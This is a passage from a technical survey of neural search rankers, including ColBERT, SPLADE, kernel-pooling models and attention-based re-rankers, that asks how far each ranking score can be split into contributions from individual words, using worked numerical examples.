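where *g_k* and *g′_k* are the slots of the query and the document. *C*(*q*) collects the constants from the tags and is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the order.

Anyone who knows about the slots can separate the two parts exactly. A tool that labels each position with its original token would credit the dense score to the markers and the prompt word. In the shingles example, the dense part would put B ahead of A if B's average slot similarity exceeded A's by more than 0.24, because 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18.

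How far the tokens explain the ranking depends on the kind of search. Across NanoBEIR, the token part alone reaches an nDCG@10 of 69.81 (out of 100), the dense part alone 69.00, and their sum 70.43. But on ArguAna, where the query is an entire argument, the token part reaches only 51.66, compared with 67.39 for the dense part. Abdallah and colleagues also match only the first 64 tokens of a query, while the dense vector covers up to 256, so tokens after the 64th can affect the dense score but have no separate contribution.

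### Whole words, removed words and learned weights

BERT splits the drug name "doxycycline" into five pieces but keeps "contain" whole, so ColBERT adds five maxima for the first word and one for the second. ColBERTer averages the embeddings of a word's pieces, so each word has one vector and one maximum. In documents, it also merges all occurrences of a word, including different grammatical forms, so a reader can see that "allergic" matched but not which mention of it matched.

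ColBERTer also learns to discard words that it doesn't need for ranking. A small linear layer computes a gate for each document word from its vector *p*, and the model multiplies the vector by the gate:

$$r=\text{ReLU}(p\cdot w+b),\qquad p_{\text{new}}=r\,p$$

If the gate *r* is zero, the model drops the word. During training, a penalty pushes the gates towards zero, while the ranking loss keeps the useful ones open. Merging the 77 BERT tokens of an average MS MARCO passage leaves 43 word vectors, and the gates reduce these to 31 in the setting Hofstätter and colleagues chose. MRR@10 was 0.387 with and without the gates.

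Shorter lists are easier to read, but the gate changes what an entry means. The model computes the gate before any query arrives, so a discarded word gets no credit even when the query contains it, although its neighbours' embeddings retain some information about it. For the remaining words, each contribution combines similarity with importance, so a word can be the best match for a query word because its gate is large, even if another word is closer in meaning.

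Weights on the query side have a similar effect. Plain MaxSim adds the maxima for "the" and "shingles" with equal weight. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *SmallReason-ColBERT*, took a finished late-interaction model with 32 million parameters, kept it fixed and trained only 129 further numbers, which turn each query embedding into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i w_i\,\max_j\,u_i\cdot v_j,\qquad w_i=\sigma(W\cdot u_i+b)$$

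The score still splits exactly into contributions, each now a weight times a best match. The model also divides the score by the sum of the weights, but this sum is the same for every document, so the ranking doesn't change. The weights raised average nDCG@10 from 19.61 to 21.41 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, but lowered it from 60.93 to 60.00 on NanoBEIR.

The weights are harder to interpret than to compute. Across about 12,000 query tokens, the rank correlation between weight and rarity was −0.02, whereas BM25 gives rare words higher weights. In a question about Hadley cells in Jupiter's atmosphere, "to" and "What" have a weight of 1.00, "Jupiter" 0.52 and "Hadley" 0.49. Abdallah and colleagues take this as a sign that the model favours tokens that mark what the question is asking for. Their evidence is thin, because only three tokens in the five queries they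 inspected had a weight above 0.90, and one of them was the noun "map". It is just as possible that the embedding at "to" encodes much of the surrounding question.

Fixed weights based on rarity, which a reader can check against a word count, gave a quarter of the gain from the learned weights, raising the BRIGHT average to 20.06.

### Letting other matches count

Several models replace the maximum with something softer. De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025), in *Unified Work Embeddings*, rank job titles and skills with a weighted average of each row, in which better matches have more weight:

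$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

A softmax makes the weights *a_ij* in each row sum to one. The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the best match, and as τ approaches zero the formula becomes MaxSim. Another option, top-k, averages only the *k* highest similarities in each row.

The choice affects both the size and the order of the contributions. For document A, using the same similarities throughout, the document tokens contribute these amounts:

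| Token in document A | Maximum | Softmax, τ = 0.1 | Average of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| pain | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| rash | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| the | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.78** | **0.71** | **0.59** |

"Rash" is irrelevant under the first rule and more important than "pain" under the third, because it comes second in both rows. Each of the three columns adds up to its score, so even with the embeddings fixed, which word matters more depends partly on the choice of rule. Under the softmax rule, the contributions also depend on each other, because removing one token raises the weights of all the others in its row.

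Whether softer rules rank better seems to depend on the material and the training. De Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of model and measured mean average precision, which rewards placing all relevant items near the top. MaxSim reached 37.63 and softmax 39.45 on mostly short texts, such as job titles and skill names. On BRIGHT, averaging the top four matches improved SmallReason-ColBERT only from 21.41 to 21.66.

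*COLMATE* (Masry, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) uses top-k for a different reason, to reduce noise in training. Its model searches images of document pages, and its document "tokens" are square patches of the image. A patch can cover several words or only part of one, so a single best patch is an unreliable training signal. The model averages the top five patches during training but uses the plain maximum for ranking, which worked better. The final score therefore splits as in ColBERT, except that each match points to an area of the page, and a reader still has to work out which words are in it.

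Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, examined the similarities that the maximum discards. If relevant documents typically contain many good matches for a query word, while wrong ones reach the top through one lucky match, then the similarities below the maximum should be higher in the relevant documents. Edy and colleagues tested this on NanoBEIR queries for which a model had failed to place the relevant document in the top ten. They sorted the similarities of all document tokens and compared the relevant document with several wrong ones.

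On the 201 queries where ColBERT-Zero failed, the study found no clear difference on average between the relevant document and the top wrong one. The exception was the ArguAna part of NanoBEIR (15 failed queries), where the relevant document was ahead once the comparison went past roughly the best tenth of its tokens. A second model, jina-embeddings-v4, showed no such exception. The pattern was the same for successful searches.

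Ignoring "rash" probably lowers accuracy only slightly for models like these, but softer rules may still be worth training. Under MaxSim, only the best cell in each row receives a training signal, so training does little to make the second-best match informative. Softmax gives every cell a signal, which may explain the gain De Lange and colleagues saw.

### Long documents have more chances

The more tokens a document has, the higher its maximum is likely to be. Suppose someone adds a sentence on another subject to document B, and a word in that sentence matches "symptoms" at 0.30. B now scores 0.80 and overtakes A. The rest of the added sentence would have pulled the averages down in the Model 1 layer, but it doesn't lower a MaxSim score.

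How serious this is depends on the encoder. In a causal encoder, the kind inside most text-generating language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Text added at the end leaves all earlier embeddings unchanged and only adds columns to the match matrix, so no row maximum can fall, and therefore the MaxSim score cannot fall either. In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, the added text also changes the earlier embeddings, so the score can rise or fall.

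Edy and colleagues measured the effect in practice by merging the 13 NanoBEIR datasets into one collection of 56,718 texts with 649 queries and running four models on it. For each text length, they calculated the average drop in nDCG@10 caused by having texts of that length in the collection, and compared it with the drop expected by chance if length made no difference.

| Model | Encoder | Vectors per text | Effect of length |
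|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v4 | causal | one per token | harm rises almost steadily with length |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | causal | one | no significant effect |
| GTE-ModernColBERT-v1 | bidirectional | one per token | only at the extremes |
| ColBERT-Zero | bidirectional | one per token | only at the extremes |

For the two bidirectional models, very short texts did less harm than chance would predict and exceptionally long ones did more. Comparing the two causal models suggests that MaxSim is the main source of the bias, since the model with one vector per text doesn't have it. But the comparison includes only one causal model of each kind, and the two differ in more than their scoring. The bidirectional models are also far smaller, with 0.15 billion parameters against the causal models' 4 billion. Long texts also cover more subjects, so any ranker can be expected to make some extra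 wrong matches. Edy and colleagues suggest repeating the test with artificial texts whose length and relevance can be varied separately.

The same best-match score is less informative in a longer text. For example, a score of 0.28 is more informative about the document when it is the best among four tokens than among two thousand.

### COIL: the best match among identical words

Gao, Dai and Callan (2021), in *COIL*, kept the maximum but restricted where it can come from. Each query token is compared only with occurrences of the same token in the document:

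$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i:\;q_i\in d}\;\;\max_{j:\;d_j=q_i}\;u_i\cdot v_j$$

The condition under the maximum restricts it to document positions *j* that hold the same token as query position *i*. A query token that doesn't occur in the document contributes nothing, as in BM25. The embeddings are still contextualised, so the score of a match depends on how the word is used. COIL does not scale the embeddings to length one, so its similarities can be well above 1.

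Gao, Dai and Callan give the example of the query "what is a cabinet in govt". The query word "cabinet" has similarities of 16.28 and 16.75 with its two occurrences in a passage about government, but 7.23 in a passage about kitchen furniture. For "what is priority pass", the word "pass" reaches 11.61 in a text on the airport lounge programme and at most 7.98 in one about a mountain pass. Even "is" has different values, 1.25 in a definition and −0.10 in "once it is converted".

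COIL's score is about as readable as a contextualised score can get. Each amount belongs to one word in the query and the same word in the document, so "of" can't match "shingles", and only the size of each match needs explaining. The drawback is that "symptoms" matches nothing in document A. With the context-free similarities of the example, A and B would tie at 0.50, and COIL could separate them only if the embedding of "shingles" differed between a text about a rash and one about a roof.

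To recover some of the lost matches, Gao, Dai and Callan created a second version, COIL-full, which adds the dot product of the two classification vectors to the score. This raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.341 to 0.355. Any connection between "symptoms" and "pain" would have to appear in the added amount, which can't be attributed to any individual word.

Uni-ColBERTer, the smallest version of ColBERTer, applies the same restriction to whole words and shrinks each vector to a single number. Each matching word contributes the product of its weight in the query and its weight in the document. To save time, the program compares short numerical codes computed from the words instead of the words themselves. Two different words can share a code, but Hofstätter and colleagues counted only 303 collisions among 1.6 million codes.

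### SPLADE: a weight for every word in the vocabulary

SPLADE, which Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant introduced in 2021, also matches only identical words, but it first adds related words to the query and the document. This solves the problem of missing words without a whole-text vector. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the aim as combining the readability of BM25's word lists with neural training.

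The model gives each text a weight for every token in BERT's vocabulary, whether or not the token occurs in the text. As *Representation Sparsification with Hybrid Thresholding for Fast SPLADE-based Document Retrieval* (2023) sets out, the calculation has three steps:

1. BERT produces a contextualised embedding *h_i* at each position *i*, and a small learned layer transforms it.
2. For each vocabulary token *j*, the model takes the dot product of the transformed embedding with *E_j*, the token's context-free embedding, and adds a learned constant *b_j*. The result measures how strongly position *i* suggests token *j*.
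3. It sets negative values to zero, applies a logarithm to dampen large ones, and keeps the maximum over all positions.

$$w_j(d)=\max_i\,\log\!\big(1+\text{ReLU}(\text{transform}(h_i)\cdot E_j+b_j)\big),\qquad s(q,d)=\sum_{j}w_j(q)\,w_j(d)$$

The query gets its weights in the same way, and the score is the inner product of the query and document weights. A training penalty, described in *CSPLADE* (2025), pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only vocabulary tokens with a positive weight in both the query and the document contribute to the score, so the sum is short enough to print.

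The maximum lets a reader trace each weight back to the text. Suppose that in document A the dot products for "symptoms" (with the constant included) are 1.2 at "rash", 0.8 at "shingles", 2.0 at "pain" and −0.5 at "the". The weight of "symptoms" is log(1 + 2.0) = 1.10, and it comes from "pain" alone. The first version of SPLADE added up the logarithms over all positions, so "pain" would have supplied 44 per cent of the weight, "rash" 32 per cent and "shingles" 24 per cent.

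With invented weights for the other words, the score for "shingles symptoms" could look like this:

| Vocabulary token | Weight in query | Weight in A | Product | Source in query | Source in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shingles | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | shingles | shingles |
| symptoms | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.32 | symptoms | pain |
| rash | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.64 | symptoms | rash |
| disease | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | shingles | shingles |

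A reader can split the whole score of 5.41 by vocabulary token, as in the table, or by adding up the products from each document token or each query token. The document tokens contribute 3.45 ("shingles"), 1.32 ("pain") and 0.64 ("rash"). The query tokens contribute 3.45 ("shingles") and 1.96 ("symptoms").

"Disease" occurs in neither text, yet it accounts for 8 per cent of the score. Such added tokens are called expansion words. This one is sensible and helps the explanation, because it names the connection between the two texts. A real SPLADE model adds many more, and they are not always so sensible. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021) compared the second version, SPLADEv2, with uniCOIL, a model that reduces COIL's vectors to single numbers. SPLADEv2's queries contained about four times as many different terms as uniCOIL's, and its documents two to four times as many.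 The paper describes the weights of such models as visibly odd on manual inspection. Punctuation marks can also receive weights, because they are part of BERT's vocabulary.

An explanation of a SPLADE ranking can't leave out the words that are not in the text, because the ranking depends on them too much. *SPRINT* (2023) restricted SPLADEv2 to the tokens that occur in each passage and tested it on eight BEIR datasets. On six of them, it did worse than uniCOIL without expansion. With expansion words in both queries and passages, SPLADEv2 gained more than uniCOIL did. The test shows how much a trained SPLADE relies on expansion, though a model trained without it might have put more weight on the words in the text.

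The deeper problem is that "disease" in the table may not mean disease, because the ranking loss doesn't require tokens to keep their ordinary meanings. If the model gave "banjo" a positive weight in every text and query about skin conditions, the inner product would work just as well. BERT's original training initially gives the vocabulary tokens sensible meanings, but training on ranking can move away from them wherever that improves the ranking.

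*The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) supports this view of the vocabulary. In its experiments, SPLADE models with a larger vocabulary kept more of their accuracy when only a few weights per text remained. The paper concludes that the vocabulary mainly determines how much the model can represent, which differs from how people use words. This does not prove that the labels are misleading, since more words would also allow finer human distinctions. Still, a reader should check an unfamiliar expansion word against its source position before assuming it has its usual meaning. In the example, "disease" came from "shingles", which makes sense. If it had come from "the", the arithmetic would be just as exact, but the label would explain much less.

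## Kernel pooling and learned aggregators: scores that split only in part

The Model 1 layer averages each row of the match matrix, and MaxSim keeps only the largest cell in each row. Kernel pooling counts how many cells in a row lie near each level of similarity, and learned weights set how much matches at each level contribute to the score. The resulting score splits exactly over the query tokens but not over the document tokens.

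### Hard bins: DRMM

Guo, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Relevance Matching Model for Ad-hoc Retrieval*, started with plain counting in a model called DRMM. They argued that relevant text can appear anywhere in a long document, so a ranker should record how strong the matches are and ignore where they occur. For each query word, DRMM computes the cosine with every document word and sorts the results into bins. In their example, the query word is "car", the document has six words, and the bins are 0.5 wide, with a separate one for exact matches:

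| Cosine | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document words** | none | injunction | rent, bump, runway | truck | car |
| **Count** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the best version, a small network turns the logarithms of these counts into one number, *z_i*, for query word *i*. A gate then weights the query words against each other:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i g_i\,z_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{\exp(w\,x_i)}{\sum_j\exp(w\,x_j)}$$

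Here *x_i* measures the word's rarity, and *w* is a single learned number. Guo and colleagues also tried the word's embedding as *x_i*, but that ranked documents less well. Each query word contributes exactly *g_i z_i* to the score. The document words "rent", "bump" and "runway" share a bin, so they are interchangeable, and the formula doesn't divide *z_i* among the bins.

The logarithm improved the ranking. On short queries for Robust04, a collection of news articles, mean average precision was 0.279 with logarithms and 0.259 with raw counts, compared with 0.255 for BM25. Later kernel models kept the logarithm, although it is the main obstacle to attributing the score to individual document tokens.

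Chios and Verberne (2020), in *Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements to the deep relevance matching model*, showed DRMM's gate weights to users as a doughnut chart. For "Nobel prize winners", the largest slice belongs to "Nobel" and the next largest to "winners". Their results page also highlighted the best passage in each document. Participants found this page significantly more explainable than an ordinary one, but were not significantly better at picking out the relevant documents. The chart could hardly have helped with that, because the gate weights depend only on the query and so are the same for every document. To explain why one document ranks above another, the page would have to show *g_i z_i*.

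### Soft bins: KNRM

Hard bins make it impossible to train the embeddings together with the ranker, because a small change in an embedding usually moves no word across the edge of a bin. The counts then stay the same, so there is no signal about which way to adjust the embedding. Xiong, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Neural Ad-hoc Ranking with Kernel Pooling*, solved this by replacing each bin with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve with a centre μ and a width σ. Their ranker, KNRM, uses eleven kernels. One is very narrow and catches exact matches, and the other ten have a width of 0.1 and centres spaced 0.2 apart from 0.9 to −0.9.

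A cell exactly at a kernel's centre counts as 1. At a distance of 0.1 it counts as 0.61, and at 0.2 as 0.14. Adding these values along a row gives a soft count of the matches near that level. KNRM takes the logarithm of each soft count, adds up the logarithms over the query words, and multiplies each kernel's total by a learned weight. (A final tanh function limits the range of the score without changing the order.)

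Xiong and colleagues illustrate the kernels with the query "Maserati" and a page title about a black Maserati Ghibli. The exact-match kernel picks up the brand, the kernel at 0.7 the model name "Ghibli", the one at 0.3 the colour, and the one at −0.1 the word "knows", which is background noise. In their trained model, a higher cosine didn't always count as stronger evidence of relevance. The kernels at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 had negative weights, so more matches at those levels lowered the score. The kernel at −0.3 had a positive weight and was the most useful one on its own. Training had moved "MH370" and "search" there, which suits people looking for news of the missing aircraft. "BMW" and "contact us" ended up at 0.3, as a sign that a page is irrelevant. Colouring the match matrix by cosine could therefore make matches that lower the score look helpful.

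The levels also change from one training run to the next. Pyreddy, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Consistency and Variation in Kernel Neural Ranking Model*, trained KNRM 50 times from random starting points. Accuracy hardly varied (mean MRR 0.355, standard deviation 0.007), but the kernel weights of the ten runs they plotted followed two distinct patterns. Runs with different patterns put many of the same word pairs in different kernels, so an explanation such as "this page ranks high because of its matches at 0.3" can be true of one run but not of another that ranks equally well.

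KNRM did need the extra levels. In tests on clicks from the Chinese search engine Sogou, its MRR was 0.338 with kernels, 0.271 with row averages and 0.226 with row maxima. Xiong and colleagues explain that the candidate documents nearly always contain the query word itself, so the maximum similarity is almost always 1 and doesn't help rank them. Contextualised embeddings weaken this argument, because two occurrences of the same word no longer have identical vectors. In the late-interaction models that Edy and colleagues examined, the matches below the maximum held little extra information, perhaps because those models were trained with MaxSim.

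### The Transformer-Kernel model

Hofstätter, Zlabinger and Hanbury (2020), in *Interpretable & Time-Budget-Constrained Contextualization for Re-Ranking*, combined kernel pooling with contextualised embeddings. Their Transformer-Kernel model (TK), which they designed for re-ranking under tight time limits, computes a score in four steps:

1. Up to three small Transformer layers, the kind of layer that BERT consists of, contextualise the query and the document separately. A learned gate sets how much context enters each embedding.
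2. The cosines between the two sets of embeddings fill a single match matrix *M*.
3. Eleven kernels turn each row of the matrix into eleven soft counts.
4. Two paths combine the soft counts. One takes their logarithms and the other divides them by the document's length.

For query token *i*, document token *j* and kernel *k*, the formulas are

$$K_i^k=\sum_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{(M_{ij}-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

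$$s_{\log}=\sum_k W_{\log}^k\sum_i\log_2 K_i^k,\qquad s_{\text{len}}=\sum_k W_{\text{len}}^k\sum_i\frac{K_i^k}{|D|},\qquad s=\beta\,s_{\log}+\gamma\,s_{\text{len}}$$

The weights *W*, β and γ are learned, and |*D*| is the number of document tokens. Changing the order of the sums gives one amount per query token:

$$s=\sum_i\left(\beta\sum_k W_{\log}^k\log_2K_i^k+\gamma\sum_k W_{\text{len}}^k\frac{K_i^k}{|D|}\right)$$

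This split is exact, and it covers the whole score because TK has no classification vector. The length path splits further, down to single token pairs, because it only adds and multiplies by constants. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues, 2021) used a version of TK without the length path, so no part of that version's score splits over document tokens.

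### Why the logarithm blocks a split over the document

Suppose a document already has one token at the centre of a kernel, so the soft count is 1 and its base-2 logarithm is 0. A second such token raises the logarithm to 1, and a third raises it to 1.585. If "pain" is added second and "rash" third, "pain" contributes 1 and "rash" contributes 0.585. Adding them in the opposite order swaps these amounts. The kernel sums over all tokens at once, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either order. Averaging the two orders gives each token 0.79, but the person explaining the score chooses that rule, which isn't part of the ranker.

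Model 1 has the same difficulty with its logarithm. There, however, a higher similarity always raises the score, so the shares within a row at least put the document tokens in a sensible order. In TK, a token counts towards several kernels, whose weights can have opposite signs. Take the "symptoms" row for the document "rash shingles pain the", with invented cosines (in brackets) and only three kernels:

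| Kernel centre | rash (0.7) | shingles (0.5) | pain (0.9) | the (0.1) | Soft count | Logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.18 | −0.5 |

On the logarithmic path, before multiplying by β, "symptoms" contributes 0.26. Removing the "pain" column lowers this amount by 3.15, removing "rash" lowers it by 1.21, and removing "shingles" raises it by 1.45. These changes are far larger than the 0.26 they are meant to explain. When a kernel loses its only close match, its soft count falls almost to zero and the logarithm becomes strongly negative, so a lack of matches at one similarity level can outweigh everything else in the row.

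Shares give more moderate figures. A token's share is its value in each kernel, divided by that kernel's soft count and multiplied by the kernel's weight, then summed over all kernels. "Pain" gets 0.93, "rash" 0.45 and "shingles" −0.39, and the shares always add up to the sum of the weights, here 1. The shares describe how the score would respond to slightly more of each token at its present similarity. They don't describe the effect of changing a similarity, since moving "rash" from 0.7 towards 0.9 raises its value in one kernel and lowers it in another.

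### Is one match matrix enough?

Hofstätter, Zlabinger and Hanbury based their case for TK on what they call an information bottleneck. All interaction between the query and the document passes through one matrix, which holds a single cosine for each token pair. A cross-encoder mixes the two texts in every layer, so it has no single place where someone could inspect all the matches.

They demonstrated this with two passages for the query "androgen receptor define". TK put a passage that defines the androgen receptor first, although BM25 had ranked it ninth. BM25's first choice, a passage about the drug enzalutamide, fell to eighth place. The amounts below include the kernel weights:

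| Kernel centre | Definition | Drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −3.1 | −5.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| All others | −14.6 | −14.6 | 0.0 |
| **Sum** | **−20.9** | **−22.8** | **1.9** |

The published totals for the logarithmic path are −11.6 and −12.8, about 0.56 times these sums, presumably because the totals include β. With the length path, the final scores are −10.6 and −11.9.

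Hofstätter and colleagues coloured the words closest to the kernels at 0.9 and 0.7 and concluded that the definition ranks higher because it has more strong matches. They also found that "define" matches the parentheses and phrases typical of definitions, such as "also known as" and "is a type", which a list of synonyms would not have revealed.

The numbers support their conclusion only indirectly. The kernel at 1.0 accounts for the entire difference, and the others cancel out, but no word in either passage is closest to 1.0, so the display has no colour for that kernel. As Hofstätter and colleagues point out, a word counts in more than one kernel, and a match at 0.9 adds 0.61 to the soft count at 1.0. The coloured words therefore probably produce the difference, but readers cannot tell how much each one contributed. The table also merges the three query words, although TK's formula could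 have given an exact amount for each.

Boytsov and Kolter objected to TK when they proposed their own Model 1 layer. They accept that TK offers some insight into a ranking, but each token pair produces several soft-match values, which they consider hard to combine into an explanation, and the last step amounts to a two-layer network with a logarithm in between. Their objection to the logarithm is weaker, because the Model 1 score also needs one before it splits into a sum. The several values per pair are a real disadvantage, because a reader needs all the kernel weights and the rest of the row to tell whether a document token helps a query token, while Model 1 shows this in one cell.

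The single matrix still helps separate the encoder's effects from those of the scoring. Kernel pooling ignores word order, so any preference for words at the start of a passage must come from the embeddings. In the 2021 study, Hofstätter and colleagues compared TK's vectors for the same word at different positions in MS MARCO passages, where answers tend to come early. The cosine between two occurrences was 0.176 lower on average when their positions differed than when they were the same. When TK was trained on passages that had been cut at a random point and had their two parts swapped, the drop was only 0.021.

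But a single match matrix does not make a score readable by itself. Ji, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Document Ranking with Learnable Late Interactions*, also compute everything from one such matrix *S*. Their aggregator, LITE, applies one small network to every row and another to every column of the result:

$$S'_{i,:}=f_{\text{row}}(S_{i,:}),\qquad S''_{:,j}=f_{\text{col}}(S'_{:,j}),\qquad s=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,S''_{ij}$$

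The last step is a weighted sum over the cells of *S*″, but it doesn't split the score by token pair. Each cell depends on the whole original matrix, so the amount at "symptoms" and "pain" may come from any other pair. Ji and colleagues proved that, with suitable encoders, this kind of aggregator can approximate any continuous scoring function even if each text is reduced to two vectors, which leaves a matrix of four cells, none of which corresponds to a particular word.

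### Aggregators over whole-text vectors: CEDR and PARADE

*CEDR* (MacAvaney, Yates and colleagues, 2019) gave older rankers such as KNRM and DRMM contextualised embeddings from BERT. It built one match matrix per BERT layer, so that training could determine which layers matter most. With 12 layers and 11 kernels, each token pair produces 132 soft-match values, compared with 11 in TK.

They also added BERT's classification vector, which for long documents is the average over all chunks. In the KNRM version, the vector joins the kernel features before the final scoring step. If that step is a single linear layer, as in KNRM itself, the score is the sum of the kernel amounts, which can be split over the query tokens, and an amount from the classification vector, which isn't attributed to any token. In the DRMM version, the vector enters the network that scores each query token. The score is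 still a sum over query tokens, but each token's amount now also depends on the vector, which summarizes both the query and the document.

Adding the vector raised nDCG@20 on Robust04 from 0.414 to 0.526 in the DRMM version and from 0.486 to 0.538 in the KNRM version. An explanation based only on the match matrices would leave out whatever produced those gains.

PARADE has no match matrix at all. Li, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *PARADE*, cut a document into passages of 225 tokens, with a new passage starting every 200 tokens. BERT reads the query together with each passage, and the aggregator combines the classification vectors *p_i* of the passages. One variant uses attention, which here means a weighted sum whose weights *a_i* come from a softmax over the passages:

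$$s(q,D)=W\cdot\sum_i a_i\,p_i=\sum_i a_i\,(W\cdot p_i)$$

This score splits exactly over passages, so a reader can see which part of a long page contributed most. A variant that takes the largest value of each coordinate across passages also has a score that splits this way, because each coordinate comes from one passage. Within a passage, both scores are as opaque as any cross-encoder's. Another variant passes the vectors through a small Transformer, which mixes information between passages before computing the score, so its score can't be split even by passage. Li and colleagues suggest that simpler combinations may work better when a single passage can answer the query.

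## Attention weights used directly as the relevance score

In PARADE, attention weights set how much each passage counts, and a later step computes the score. Newer rankers use attention weights as the score itself. They take the weights from a large language model while it reads a prompt containing the query and all the candidate documents. The model doesn't have to generate any text.

### Attention in a decoder

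These rankers use decoders, the language models that produce text one token at a time. Each layer of a decoder contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 1,024 heads in total. At each position *t*, a head computes a weight for every position *j* up to and including *t*:

$$a_{t\to j}=\frac{\exp(x_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{n})}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp(x_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{n})}$$

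Here *x_t* and *k_j* are vectors of length *n* that the head computes from the embeddings at the two positions. (Machine-learning papers call *x_t* a query vector, which is unrelated to a search query.) The weights from each position sum to 1. The head uses them to average information from the positions they cover, and the layer adds the result to the embedding at *t*.

A token's attention weight for any later position is zero, so the prompt has to put the query after the documents for the query tokens to attend to them. When the query appears only at the end, a document token's embedding can't depend on the query, as in ColBERT, but it can depend on documents earlier in the prompt.

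### In-context re-ranking

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-rankers*, built a ranker on these weights that needs no training. Their method, in-context re-ranking (ICR), has five steps:

1. Write an instruction, the documents and the query into one prompt. The documents go in reverse order, so the best candidates from the first stage are closest to the query.
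2. Run the model once. For each document token, add up the attention it receives from all query tokens, over all heads and layers, and divide by the number of query tokens.
3. Replace the query with "N/A", compute the same sum, and subtract it.
4. Within each document, drop every token whose result is more than two standard deviations below the document's mean.
5. Add up the remaining results to get the document's score.

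As a formula, this is

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{j\in d^*}\left(\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\sum_{h}a^{h}_{i\to j}-c_j\right)$$

where *h* runs over all heads in all layers, *c_j* is the amount that token *j* receives from "N/A", and *d*\* contains the tokens that remain after step 4.

The subtraction corrects for attention unrelated to the query. An unbiased ranker would give all documents the same score for an empty query. Chen and colleagues found instead that documents at the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention than those in the middle, and that titles, names and punctuation attracted more than other tokens. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, nDCG@10 fell from 38.1 to 28.8 without the correction. The second run adds only about 30 per cent to the computation, because the model can reuse its results for the documents.

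### Splitting an attention score

The example below shows how the sum works for the query "shingles symptoms" and two documents, A ("rash shingles pain the") and B ("roof shingles repair the"). The numbers are invented and describe a single head. ICR adds up such tables for all heads.

| | From "shingles" | From "symptoms" | Average | With "N/A" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
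| shingles | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| pain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| **Document A** | **0.28** | **0.30** | **0.29** | **0.11** | **0.18** |
| **Document B** | **0.21** | **0.11** | **0.16** | **0.11** | **0.05** |
| Rest of the prompt | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.78 | −0.23 |

Step 4 changes nothing here, because in a text of four tokens none can be two standard deviations below the mean. A scores 0.18, and the document tokens' shares in the last column add up to exactly this score. This exact split is possible because the score has no logarithm, unlike Model 1's. "Rash" also keeps its credit, which it loses under MaxSim.

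Before the subtraction, every pair of tokens also has an exact share. "Symptoms" gives "pain" 0.14 of its attention, so their share is 0.07 after dividing by the number of query tokens, which is two. The 0.02 that "pain" receives from "N/A" is tied to "pain" but to neither query word. The simplest solution is to subtract half of it from each of the two pairs that include "pain", which leaves 0.06 for "symptoms" and "pain" and 0.01 for "shingles" and "pain".

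### A score that depends on the other candidates

ICR's score for a document depends on the other documents in the prompt, because the attention from each query token adds up to one over the whole prompt, so more attention to one document leaves less for the rest. The rankers in the earlier sections score each document independently.

This competition can reverse the order of two documents. Suppose a prompt contains B and document C ("fever rash pain the"). "Shingles" gives them 0.21 and 0.08 of its attention, and "symptoms" gives them 0.11 and 0.29. Averaged over the two query tokens, C's score before calibration is 0.185 and B's is 0.16. Suppose a medical text is then added that takes half of the attention from "symptoms" and almost none from "shingles". If nothing else changes, C falls to 0.1125 and B to 0.1325, which puts B ahead. An explanation of an ICR score therefore has to include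 the list of candidates.

Deleting a word from one document also changes every document's score. If someone removes "pain" from A and all other vectors stay the same, the attention that "pain" received goes to the remaining tokens in proportion to their weights. A's calibrated score falls from 0.18 to about 0.126, a smaller drop than the 0.07 that "pain" contributed. B's calibrated score rises from 0.05 to about 0.061.

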